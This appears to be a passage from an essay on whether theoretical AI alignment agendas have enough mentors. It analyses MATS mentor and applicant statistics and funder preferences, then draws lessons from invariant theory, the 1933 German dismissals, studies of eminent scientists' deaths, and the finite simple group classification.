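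The number of trainees also grew, from 60 in summer 2023 to 77 in winter 2024–25, when the agency mentors' ten trainees made up 13% of the total. So theorists at MATS have mostly kept their places but missed out on the growth. The replacement condition depends more on the number of mentors than on their share, and the number of theory mentors, though small, has held steady. But their share affects how many of the field's future advisors, grantmakers and managers have any experience of theory.

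The names also changed a good deal between cohorts. None of the theorists appears in all four lists that name mentors. A newcomer could work with Kosoy in winter 2022–23 and again a year later, but not in the summer between.

### Supply or selection

After the summer 2023 cohort, Ryan Kidd, who became co-executive director of MATS in 2022 and chief executive in 2026, wrote in the discussion of MATS's retrospective that the programme had turned down only about two of the people who volunteered, despite a broad call for mentors. MATS accepted 15 mentors, so its acceptance rate was nearly 90%. It could not have had many more theory mentors that summer, because almost nobody else had offered.

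MATS's acceptance rate for mentors had halved by winter 2024–25. The number of applicants rose again for summer 2025, to 115, and a reader who counted 55 mentors on MATS's website put the acceptance rate at 47%. One commenter was surprised that so many people wanted to mentor, because they had assumed that senior researchers were too busy.

The acceptance rate fell because the number of people offering to mentor grew even faster than the number MATS accepted, which more than tripled between summer 2023 and summer 2025. The main limit shifted from the supply of mentors in 2023 to the number of places by winter 2024–25, so MATS had to choose among candidates. The nine agency candidates it turned down that winter are the clearest sign that selection, too, can now limit who gets trained in theoretical research, although some of them may not have been good mentors and some may have worked on subjects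 far from agent foundations.

MATS announced 100 mentors for summer 2026. The acceptance rate for mentors would have fallen below its 2025 level only if more than about 210 people had applied to mentor. However, the number of mentors has become a poor measure of available supervision. There were only 120 fellows, and dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects to one large group of fellows and often supervised them jointly.

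A programme can attract more mentor applicants and still not have enough good ones. MATS did not fill all its trainee places in winter 2024–25, partly because some mentors took fewer trainees than it had offered them. In September 2026 it still wanted someone to headhunt mentors, which suggests that some of the best ones don't apply.

### A waiting list for theory

The summer 2026 applications are a more direct test of whether theory lacked mentors or suitable newcomers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 people through the selection process. The analysis is unsigned and appears on a separate website from MATS's own, so its figures call for some caution. Applicants first ticked the tracks that interested them. Those who passed two rounds of screening then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to those ranked near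 the top and put the rest on a waiting list.

| Stage | Ticked theory | Did not tick theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,516 |
| Reached the mentors | 229 | 575 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 75 | 114 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 90 |
| Went on the waiting list | 39 | 24 |

Applicants who ticked theory were slightly less likely to reach the mentors, but mentors ranked a third of those who did, compared with a fifth of the other applicants who reached them. Yet only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 79% of the other ranked applicants, a difference too large to be due to chance.

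Mentors had looked at these 39 people and considered them good enough to rank, so one more theory mentor with two places might well have filled both from the waiting list. This comes close to the evidence needed to support the mentor explanation, and it counts against the idea that theory has too few capable newcomers.

There are other possible explanations. Theory mentors may rank more people for each place they have. People could also tick several tracks, and at least 16 of the 39 had also ticked the empirical track, so some were probably waiting for an empirical mentor. For the same reason, there were at most 36 theory fellows, and at least 17 of those 36 had also ticked the empirical track. A waiting list shows a shortage of places, which could result from a lack of money, desks or housing as easily as from a lack of mentors' time.

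In summer 2023 at least one mentor had the opposite problem and took nobody, because none of their applicants met their standards. Rocket and colleagues don't say what this mentor worked on.

### Why MATS favours work that experiments can check

A third of the final projects at MATS in summer 2023 were evaluations or demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. One reader worried that MATS was giving too much weight to projects with quick, clear feedback and neglecting more speculative ones.

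Kidd replied that MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on systems built with roughly today's methods. He thought that projects which often "touch reality" usually offered the best chance of reducing catastrophic risk. MATS supported speculative agendas because one of them might lead to a better way of seeing the whole problem, and as a fallback in case the main approaches failed. He pointed out that the same cohort had included agent foundations, cooperative AI and activation engineering, the steering method that Turner's team had helped to develop.

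When asked what the right proportions would be, the critic suggested, without much confidence, that evaluations and interpretability should each have had about half the share they got, or less. That would have freed about a quarter of the cohort for other work. But MATS had turned away only two would-be mentors, so it could hardly have filled those places with theory that summer, even if it had agreed with the critic.

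Kidd's reasoning works well for a portfolio that MATS can adjust every few months. If experiments show that a speculative agenda matters more than expected, MATS can give it more places next time. The reasoning works less well if the agenda's only mentors have left by then. Keeping one or two mentors in an agenda preserves the option of expanding it, which is a reason to support some agendas even when MATS doubts that their next result will be useful. That option is less secure if the agenda relies on the same two or three mentors every year and none of their trainees becomes a mentor.

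### What employers and funders told MATS

MATS also tries to train the kinds of people employers want. In the winter and spring of 2024 it conducted 31 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, reports the results.

One interview study divided researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas and agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Almost every organisation wanted Iterators, and the growing ones also wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, partly because most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's ideas and didn't need someone else to develop new ones. One interviewee complained that plenty of people had big ideas but the ideas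 weren't very good.

Funders of independent researchers saw no shortage of talented applicants. They wanted fewer speculative new agendas and more proposals on a few existing directions they considered promising, such as those in Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals and the agendas of MATS mentors.

Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not simply theorists. The report's examples include Christiano and Turner. Someone who joined Kosoy to prove theorems would be working on an existing agenda, which is what funders said they preferred. The interviews therefore show that funders are reluctant to pay for new agendas, but they are weaker evidence of whether funders would support newcomers to an old theoretical one.

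The report's account of how Connectors develop does apply to theory, though. Connectors improve through long discussions of their ideas with experienced people, and may produce little along the way. Those people are busy, and many work in communities that are hard to enter. Experts usually need to talk to someone repeatedly over several weeks to identify them as a promising Connector. MATS admitted that ten weeks were too short to create a researcher. It said it relied on choosing people who were "90 percent of the way there", which for a theorist must mean having already learned from someone.

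The report presents a consensus distilled from anonymous interviews with 31 people. It doesn't show how many of them held a given view, or how strongly the others disagreed.

For the second study, John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews in late 2025. He identified the shortage of senior supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. These organisations couldn't train juniors, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. Resolution, for example, decided to hire only experienced people. Juniors need supervision before they can work independently, so this kind of hiring perpetuates the shortage.

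MATS chose the organisations itself. It also has an interest in finding that the field needs more mentoring, because it provides mentoring and was asking for donations in the same report. The interviews don't compare theory with other work. An interpretability team with 30 vacancies and five supervisors might have a worse shortage than an agent foundations group with two vacancies and one supervisor, though only the interpretability team could survive losing a supervisor.

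### How funders' preferences spread

Funders support researchers directly and also influence which mentors MATS chooses. Kidd said in 2023 that the mix of mentors depended partly on funders' preferences. He mostly agreed with those preferences, but he wanted a wider range of funders so that MATS could support more speculative research.

Together with the 2024 interviews, this suggests that an early advantage can reinforce itself. Funders' preferences affect who becomes a MATS mentor, and funders then look favourably on proposals that follow MATS mentors' agendas. The effect continued after the main programme in 2023. When MATS chose which trainees could stay for an extension, it considered whether they had won an outside grant, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, and it accepted 25 of the 33 applicants. Each of these decisions is reasonable, because a grant is evidence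 that another expert likes the work. But if the experts rely on one another's choices, several approvals may reflect little more than one opinion.

Large funders have supported some theory. The UK AI Security Institute has backed ARC, and Coefficient Giving has backed Resolution. But the $108 million guaranteed to Resolution is over 400 times what AFFINE received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and Kosoy could not raise enough for one salary. The theorists who received the larger sums already had teams and could test at least some of their ideas on neural networks. This fits what funders said in 2024 about preferring a few established directions, but they may also simply have judged these groups to be better.

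Funding for theoretical alignment research will help its established leaders more than newcomers unless some of it pays for training. MATS can add places only when mentors want to take on more trainees, and well-funded organisations are now competing to hire those mentors.

### A drift towards easier problems

In 2024 John Wentworth, who had mentored in three of the early MATS cohorts, instead attributed the field's troubles to newcomers and funders drifting towards easier problems. If he is right, adding mentors to a hard agenda would help little, because many of the people they trained would soon move to easier problems, and funders would encourage them to.

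This claim is about r in the replacement condition, the share of newcomers who stay, whereas a shortage of mentors lowers the number who start. The two problems can look identical a few years later, when the agenda has hardly anyone left.

Newcomers have good reasons to choose work that gives quick results. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, three-quarters of trainees still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Some mentors told trainees not to worry about output and to change direction often to develop better judgment. This may train a theorist well, but it could leave the trainee with nothing to show the next employer or funder.

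The fall in theory's share of MATS mentors and Turner's move from shard theory to experiments are also consistent with a drift. The summer 2026 applications fit Wentworth's account less well. Almost a third of applicants ticked theory, and mentors had more suitable theory applicants than they could take. However, ticking a box takes little effort, and people may drift only after they have tried a hard problem and failed. Testing this would require following theory trainees for several years and comparing those who had a secure job with those who had to look for grants.

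Kidd's reply to the similar complaint in 2023 also applies to Wentworth's. Researchers discover mistakes early when a project can soon be tested against evidence, and this may be worth more than choosing the deepest question. MIRI's experience supports Kidd to some extent. Taylor chose problems for their importance and then found that she couldn't make progress on them, and leaving such problems can be good judgment.

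It is hard to tell whether an easier problem will lead back to the original one or replace it. ARC's work on networks with random weights will have been a useful step if its methods eventually extend to trained networks, but if ARC is still improving its estimates for random networks in ten years, the work will be a good example of the drift Wentworth describes. An experienced mentor may be able to tell the difference earlier, so a lack of mentors could make drift more likely.

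### Whether AI systems reduce the need for mentors

AI systems already do some of the work that mentors used to do when choosing trainees. Before summer 2026, each mentor or group at MATS reviewed its own applicants. That summer, language models screened the applications and scored them against fixed criteria, so 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the mentors. If an application takes ten minutes to read, this saved the mentors more than 200 hours.

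The same unsigned analysis (MATS, 2026) also tested how well the score for the empirical track, which gave half its weight to research skills and only 7% to mathematics, predicted which applicants mentors would later rank. When an applicant ranked by a mentor was compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. Among applicants who had reached the mentors, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

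But this measures how well the score predicted mentors' choices, and predicting who will do good research is much harder. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These results understate how much applications reveal, because only people who had already been selected were rated. They still suggest that mentors learn most of what matters about trainees by working with them.

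Teichman's interviewees thought that AI was making human judgment more valuable. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they could spot and fix badly designed code. Juniors tended to accept it, and someone had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people who could choose research directions and check AI systems' work. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, although few had wanted them in 2024.

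When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the forecasts in the 2024 report, Teichman said MATS had not done so formally, but he thought they were roughly right. The interviewees were describing software engineering more than theory. If anything, their point is stronger for theory, because an engineer can often run bad code and see it fail, while a theorist may need longer to notice that an AI system has correctly proved something unimportant.

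AI could raise m, the number of newcomers per mentor, without the loss of quality that the interviewees feared. A trainee could ask a language model to explain the background, find a counterexample or check a lemma, and save the weekly meeting for questions of judgment. MATS has already relieved mentors of some routine work by employing research managers, who help trainees plan projects and solve practical problems. They saved the median mentor about four hours over the winter 2023–24 programme.

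The same tools could also remove the simple tasks that newcomers learn from. If an AI system can develop one of Kosoy's sketched ideas in an afternoon, she won't need a fellow to do it. She may make faster progress, but nobody else will have learned how she thinks. Researchers agree to mentor at MATS partly because trainees help with their research. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said they would take the time for another trainee from their own projects. Mentors who can get the same help from an AI system have less reason to give up that time.

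## What older sciences show about fields that lose their teachers

MIRI began the oldest of these alignment agendas in 2013, so their histories are too short to show what happens to a subject decades after its last teachers have gone. Mathematics and biology have longer records, and in some cases they lost senior researchers to death or persecution for reasons unrelated to the merit of the research. Those cases make it easier to separate the effect of losing a mentor from the effect of judgments about the work.

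### How invariant theory declined

In the second half of the nineteenth century, many leading algebraists worked on invariant theory, the study of expressions in a polynomial's coefficients that stay the same after a change of variables. The best-known example is the discriminant, b² − 4ac, of the polynomial ax² + bx + c. The polynomial x² − 5x + 6 has roots 2 and 3, and its discriminant is 25 − 24 = 1. Replacing x with x + 1 gives x² − 3x + 2, which has roots 1 and 2. Two of the three coefficients have changed, but the discriminant, 9 − 8, is still 1. It stays the same because it equals a² times the square of the difference between the roots, and the substitution moves both roots by the same amount.

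Polynomials of higher degree have more complicated invariants, which mathematicians calculated by hand. At degree four, every invariant is a combination of two basic ones. The subject's main question was whether a finite list of basic invariants always exists. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that it does for polynomials in x of any degree, using a method that could in principle produce the list. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite list also exists for polynomials in any number of variables.

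Hilbert first showed that any collection of polynomials, however large, contains a finite list from which one can make all the others by multiplying those on the list by polynomials and adding the results. He then showed that if the collection consists of invariants, the multipliers can be invariants too. Each multiplier has a lower degree than the invariant it helps to make, so one can break the multipliers down in the same way and continue until only the finite list is left. This proves that a list exists without showing what is on it, much as we know that two people in a group of thirteen share a birth month without knowing which two. In 1893 Hilbert published a procedure for finding the list, but in most cases it was far too long to carry out by hand.

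According to the usual story, invariant theory died out because Hilbert had answered its main question and nothing important was left to do. If so, mathematicians left the field because of a judgment about its merit, and that judgment was unusually well founded because it rested on a proof.

Charles Fisher examined this story in *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966) and *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967). He pointed out that a theorem can remove the main reason for a research programme without ending it. Hilbert later hoped to prove that mathematics is consistent and complete, and Gödel showed that this was impossible. Hilbert and others kept working on mathematical logic because it had many other questions. Invariant theory also had other questions, including what was on the lists.

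Invariant theory also still attracted at least a few people after its supposed death. Fisher assembled biographies of invariant theorists in Britain, the United States and Germany. Among these theorists were John Grace and Alfred Young, both born in 1873, and Herbert Turnbull, who was a child when Hilbert published his theorems and lived until 1961.

Few of these people trained successors, and the reasons differed between countries. British universities did not offer a PhD until 1917, and Young spent about thirty years as a country clergyman. James Joseph Sylvester trained some of the first American PhDs at Johns Hopkins University, but he returned to England in 1883, and Fabian Franklin, one of his former students and colleagues in America, later left mathematics for journalism. In Germany, Gordan supervised Emmy Noether, whose 1907 thesis listed more than 300 expressions of the kind he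 studied. She then took up the more abstract algebra that Hilbert's proofs had helped to start and trained students in that instead, much as Alex Cloud of Team Shard became a mentor for another agenda.

Noether's choice suggests that a lack of teachers alone doesn't explain the decline. She had one of the best teachers available and left because she found better mathematics elsewhere. Young's case supports the opposite view, since he kept producing important results but had few students to pass them on to.

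Critics may call a theory unimportant, too hard or too dependent on calculation, but Fisher saw such complaints as one side of a dispute between groups of mathematicians. An outsider who uses them to explain why the theory failed has merely taken that side. Fisher thought the dispute ends only when one of the groups disappears.

That is too strong, because Hilbert's proof did settle whether finite lists exist. But no proof can settle whether the remaining questions are worth devoting a career to, and in this respect Fisher's point also applies to alignment. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, the disagreement stopped mattering inside MIRI, though nobody had shown which side was right.

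Fisher also observed that scientists seldom think about creating successors unless their speciality is growing, shrinking or under attack. A university post doesn't guarantee that a speciality will continue. He thought that a new physics professor would probably work on something close to their predecessor's subject, but that a new mathematics professor might have completely different interests. A university chair would give an agent foundations researcher a salary and students, but the department might still drop the agenda when they retired.

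### Recovering a subject from its texts

Invariant theory did come back. In 1965 David Mumford used ideas from Hilbert's 1893 paper in a new theory for classifying geometric objects. Gian-Carlo Rota and his collaborators later reworked the symbolic method, a nineteenth-century shorthand for calculating invariants, so that modern mathematicians could follow it. In 2017 Marc Olive published a modern version of Gordan's method, almost 150 years after the original.

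This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve an alignment agenda on paper. The laser builders Collins studied could not succeed from written sources alone, but mathematicians can check an old calculation line by line. They also had good textbooks with many worked examples, including one that Grace and Young published in 1903.

The revival of invariant theory isn't a clean test of whether texts are enough, because the subject never completely lost its experts. Turnbull died 68 years after Hilbert's second paper appeared, and Hermann Weyl wrote an influential book on related questions in 1939. The mathematicians who revived it were also accomplished, with university posts and their own reasons for wanting its results. Mumford was trying to solve problems in geometry and had no particular interest in completing Gordan's lists.

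Someone trying to revive agent foundations from its papers could check the proof that logical inductors exist. They would have more trouble finding out why MIRI dropped particular approaches, since much of that reasoning is in internal documents or people's memories. The revival might also come too late. A seventy-year delay is tolerable in pure mathematics, but most people who work on alignment want results before AI systems become much more capable than people.

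### Doctoral students after the dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. Over the next two years the universities dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to measure how much professors affect their doctoral students' careers. The best students tend to choose the best departments, so simply comparing good and bad departments would be misleading. Instead, he compared the change in students' results after 1933 in departments that had lost professors with the change in departments that had not. His data cover 690 people who received mathematics PhDs from German universities between 1923 and 1938.

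He scored each professor by counting later citations to the papers they had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, then dividing by eight, the number of years. A professor with two papers, cited 10 and 6 times, scores 2. A department's quality is its professors' average score. The dismissed professors were 18% of all professors but had produced 47% of the citation-weighted output, so average quality fell sharply in some of the strongest departments.

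The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a department's quality. The averages are for all students in the data.

| Outcome for the student | Average | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any later citations to their work | 30% | 16 percentage points |
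| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for whole careers. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated almost immediately, so they could hardly supervise their students from a distance. Times Higher Education reported in 2010 that students supervised by highly cited professors had suffered most.

The figures measure changes in a department's average score, not the effect of losing one's own supervisor. If a department has three professors who score 1, 2 and 3, dismissing the best lowers the average from 2 to 1.5, but dismissing the weakest raises it to 2.5. The average rose in ten departments, where a student could lose a supervisor and still count as being in an improved department. The data also include only students who finished, so they leave out anyone who gave up when their supervisor left. This probably makes the harm look smaller than it was.

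To separate the effect of the dismissals from everything else the Nazis did to universities, Waldinger compared departments in the same years. This removes the effects of policies that affected students everywhere in the same way, as most should have because government policy was highly centralised. He also repeated the analysis without the Jewish students, who faced discrimination themselves, and got similar results.

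Established researchers depended less on their department colleagues. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of a professor's department made no difference to their productivity, but the quality of their coauthors did. He suggested that young researchers need their department more because they don't yet have a network outside it.

This is the evidence from older sciences that most closely matches alignment theory, because it concerns mathematicians at the start of their careers. A newcomer to a small agenda may be even more vulnerable than the German students, most of whom still had other professors and a degree to finish. If Demski stopped mentoring, for example, a newcomer who wanted to work on tiling would have nobody else to apply to. But Waldinger measured the students' careers, not whether they continued their supervisors' research. His data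 would count a dismissed geometer's student who became a professor of statistics as a success, even though that would not help an agenda that needed a new geometer.

Large fields can also depend on a few teachers. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) looked at eight highly selective economics PhD programmes and found that a minority of advisers did most of the advising. They did not study departures, but their result suggests that which professors leave a field may matter more than how many.

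### Colleagues of scientists who died

A researcher's death can also show how the loss affects colleagues. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They tracked 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors on the staff of American medical schools, and matched almost all of them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthor was still alive.

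The coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals they published in, fell by 5% to 8% after the death. The fall became clear only after three or four years, and there was no sign of recovery.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, since output fell more among those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. Grief seemed an unlikely cause because its effect should have been greatest early on and then faded. If the coauthors had merely lost a skill they needed for joint projects, the closest and most recent collaborators should have suffered much more than the others, but the differences were small and statistically insignificant. Nor did output fall more when the dead scientist had connections to the committees that award research grants.

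Former trainees did no worse than other coauthors, which seems to conflict with Waldinger's results. But the sample included only trainees who already had posts at medical schools and had finished their training at least five years before the death, so it left out the people most likely to need a mentor.

The study suggests that experienced researchers on a small alignment agenda can do without a leader if they keep their jobs. ARC's continued work after Christiano left is consistent with this. The study is much less informative about MIRI's former team, whose members lost their salaries as well as their institution. A permanent fall of 8% is also very different from months spent searching for grants.

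### Newcomers after a death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) shifted the focus from colleagues to whole fields. Its title comes from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

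"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" defined each subfield by starting with a paper from the last five years of a scientist's life on which the scientist was the last author, normally the head of the laboratory. A program then found papers on similar topics by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. For one paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, it found 72. This method ignores who worked with whom or cited whom, so it can detect newcomers whom the scientist never met. The study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 that had not.

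After a scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death. In a subfield that produced 100 papers a year, not counting the dead scientist's own, collaborators' output would fall from 11 papers to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97, for a total of about 105. Azoulay and colleagues estimated the overall rise directly at 5.2%, but with a wide margin of error.

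The growth came largely from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed the subfield's mainstream questions, but drew on more recent research from outside it and mostly did not cite the dead scientist. Their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. The growth was greatest in subfields where the dead scientist had been losing momentum.

Few of the 452 eminent scientists were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three had sat on the committees that review government grant applications, and only three had edited journals. More newcomers arrived after the deaths of the most accomplished scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer newcomers seemed to arrive where the remaining collaborators formed a close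 group or held much of the funding, though these differences were often too small to be statistically reliable.

The newcomers wrote more papers in the affected subfields by writing fewer in others. Their total output did not increase, so part of the affected subfields' gain came at the expense of other subfields.

### Why students can suffer while a field gains

These results are compatible because they describe different people. Waldinger followed students, who had few other sources of help. Azoulay's first study followed established colleagues, who lost a source of ideas but kept their posts, and the second followed a topic, regardless of who worked on it. A supervisor's death can damage a student's career while encouraging an outsider to enter the field. *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), MIT's announcement of the first study, had already reported the researchers' suggestion that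 as one network of colleagues shrinks, another might slowly grow to replace it.

A topic can also thrive while an agenda on it ends, since an agenda includes a particular method. The newcomers to biomedical subfields kept the main questions but brought ideas from elsewhere, so many of them were probably starting new agendas. If the same happened in alignment, information theorists might do excellent work on tiling while nobody was left who could continue Demski's approach to it. That might be good for alignment even though his agenda had ended.

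Outsiders might not come to alignment theory if it lost its mentors. American medical schools had more than 200,000 staff in 2015, many of whom could move to a neighbouring topic without changing jobs. Far fewer people work in fields close to alignment theory, and most of those further away, such as mathematics professors, have no grants to work on it. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields where people work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. They suggest that succession may be smoother in those fields, but they did not test this.

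The arithmetic also changes when one person writes most of the papers. The calculation for a biomedical subfield left out the dead scientist's own papers, which matters little if they were a small share of the total. But an AI alignment agenda might produce ten papers a year, six by its leader, three by collaborators and one by outsiders. If the leader leaves and the others' output changes by the same percentages as in biomedicine, the total falls to about 3.5 papers a year.

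Finally, outsiders learn nothing from a scientist's death about whether the scientist's questions were worth asking, whereas MIRI's loss of hope in agent foundations gave them a reason to stay away. A founder who leaves for another job, as Christiano did, gives them a weaker reason.

Of the alignment cases, ARC most resembles the biomedical pattern, because it drew in people from other fields after Christiano left. But the new goal that made this easier came partly from Neyman, who had trained at ARC, so ARC needed a successor before it could make much use of outsiders.

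### A second proof for the next generation

Group theorists foresaw losing their experts and had time to prepare. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a solid object. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. For example, the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron looking the same form a finite simple group. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

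About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, in several hundred papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large case still depended on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof more than 1,000 pages long. Specialists had known about the gap for years, but a student who relied on the announcement would have thought the proof was complete.

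The announcement probably also discouraged recruits by making the subject look finished, as Hilbert's theorems may have done in invariant theory. The people who understood how the hundreds of papers fitted together were getting older. If they died before passing on that understanding, later mathematicians would still have the papers, but might struggle to repair a mistake or even find a particular argument.

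Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore set out to write a shorter, better organised second proof that others could learn from. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Ten volumes had come out by 2023, with more planned. Inna Capdeboscq, a younger mathematician, coauthored the later volumes, so the project has helped bring in a new expert as well as preserve what the older ones knew.

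Alignment theorists could do something similar for their finished results. A textbook on logical induction or infra-Bayesianism by the people who developed it would save newcomers from piecing the subject together from old posts. But the group theorists already had a theorem and knew roughly how to prove it. Much of what a mentor in agent foundations has to teach is which of several half-formed definitions is worth another year's work, and the group theorists did not have to explain that kind of choice.

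They also had university salaries while working on a project that has run since the early 1980s. If Demski had to spend a year looking for his next grant, most of his recorded meetings would probably stay unedited.
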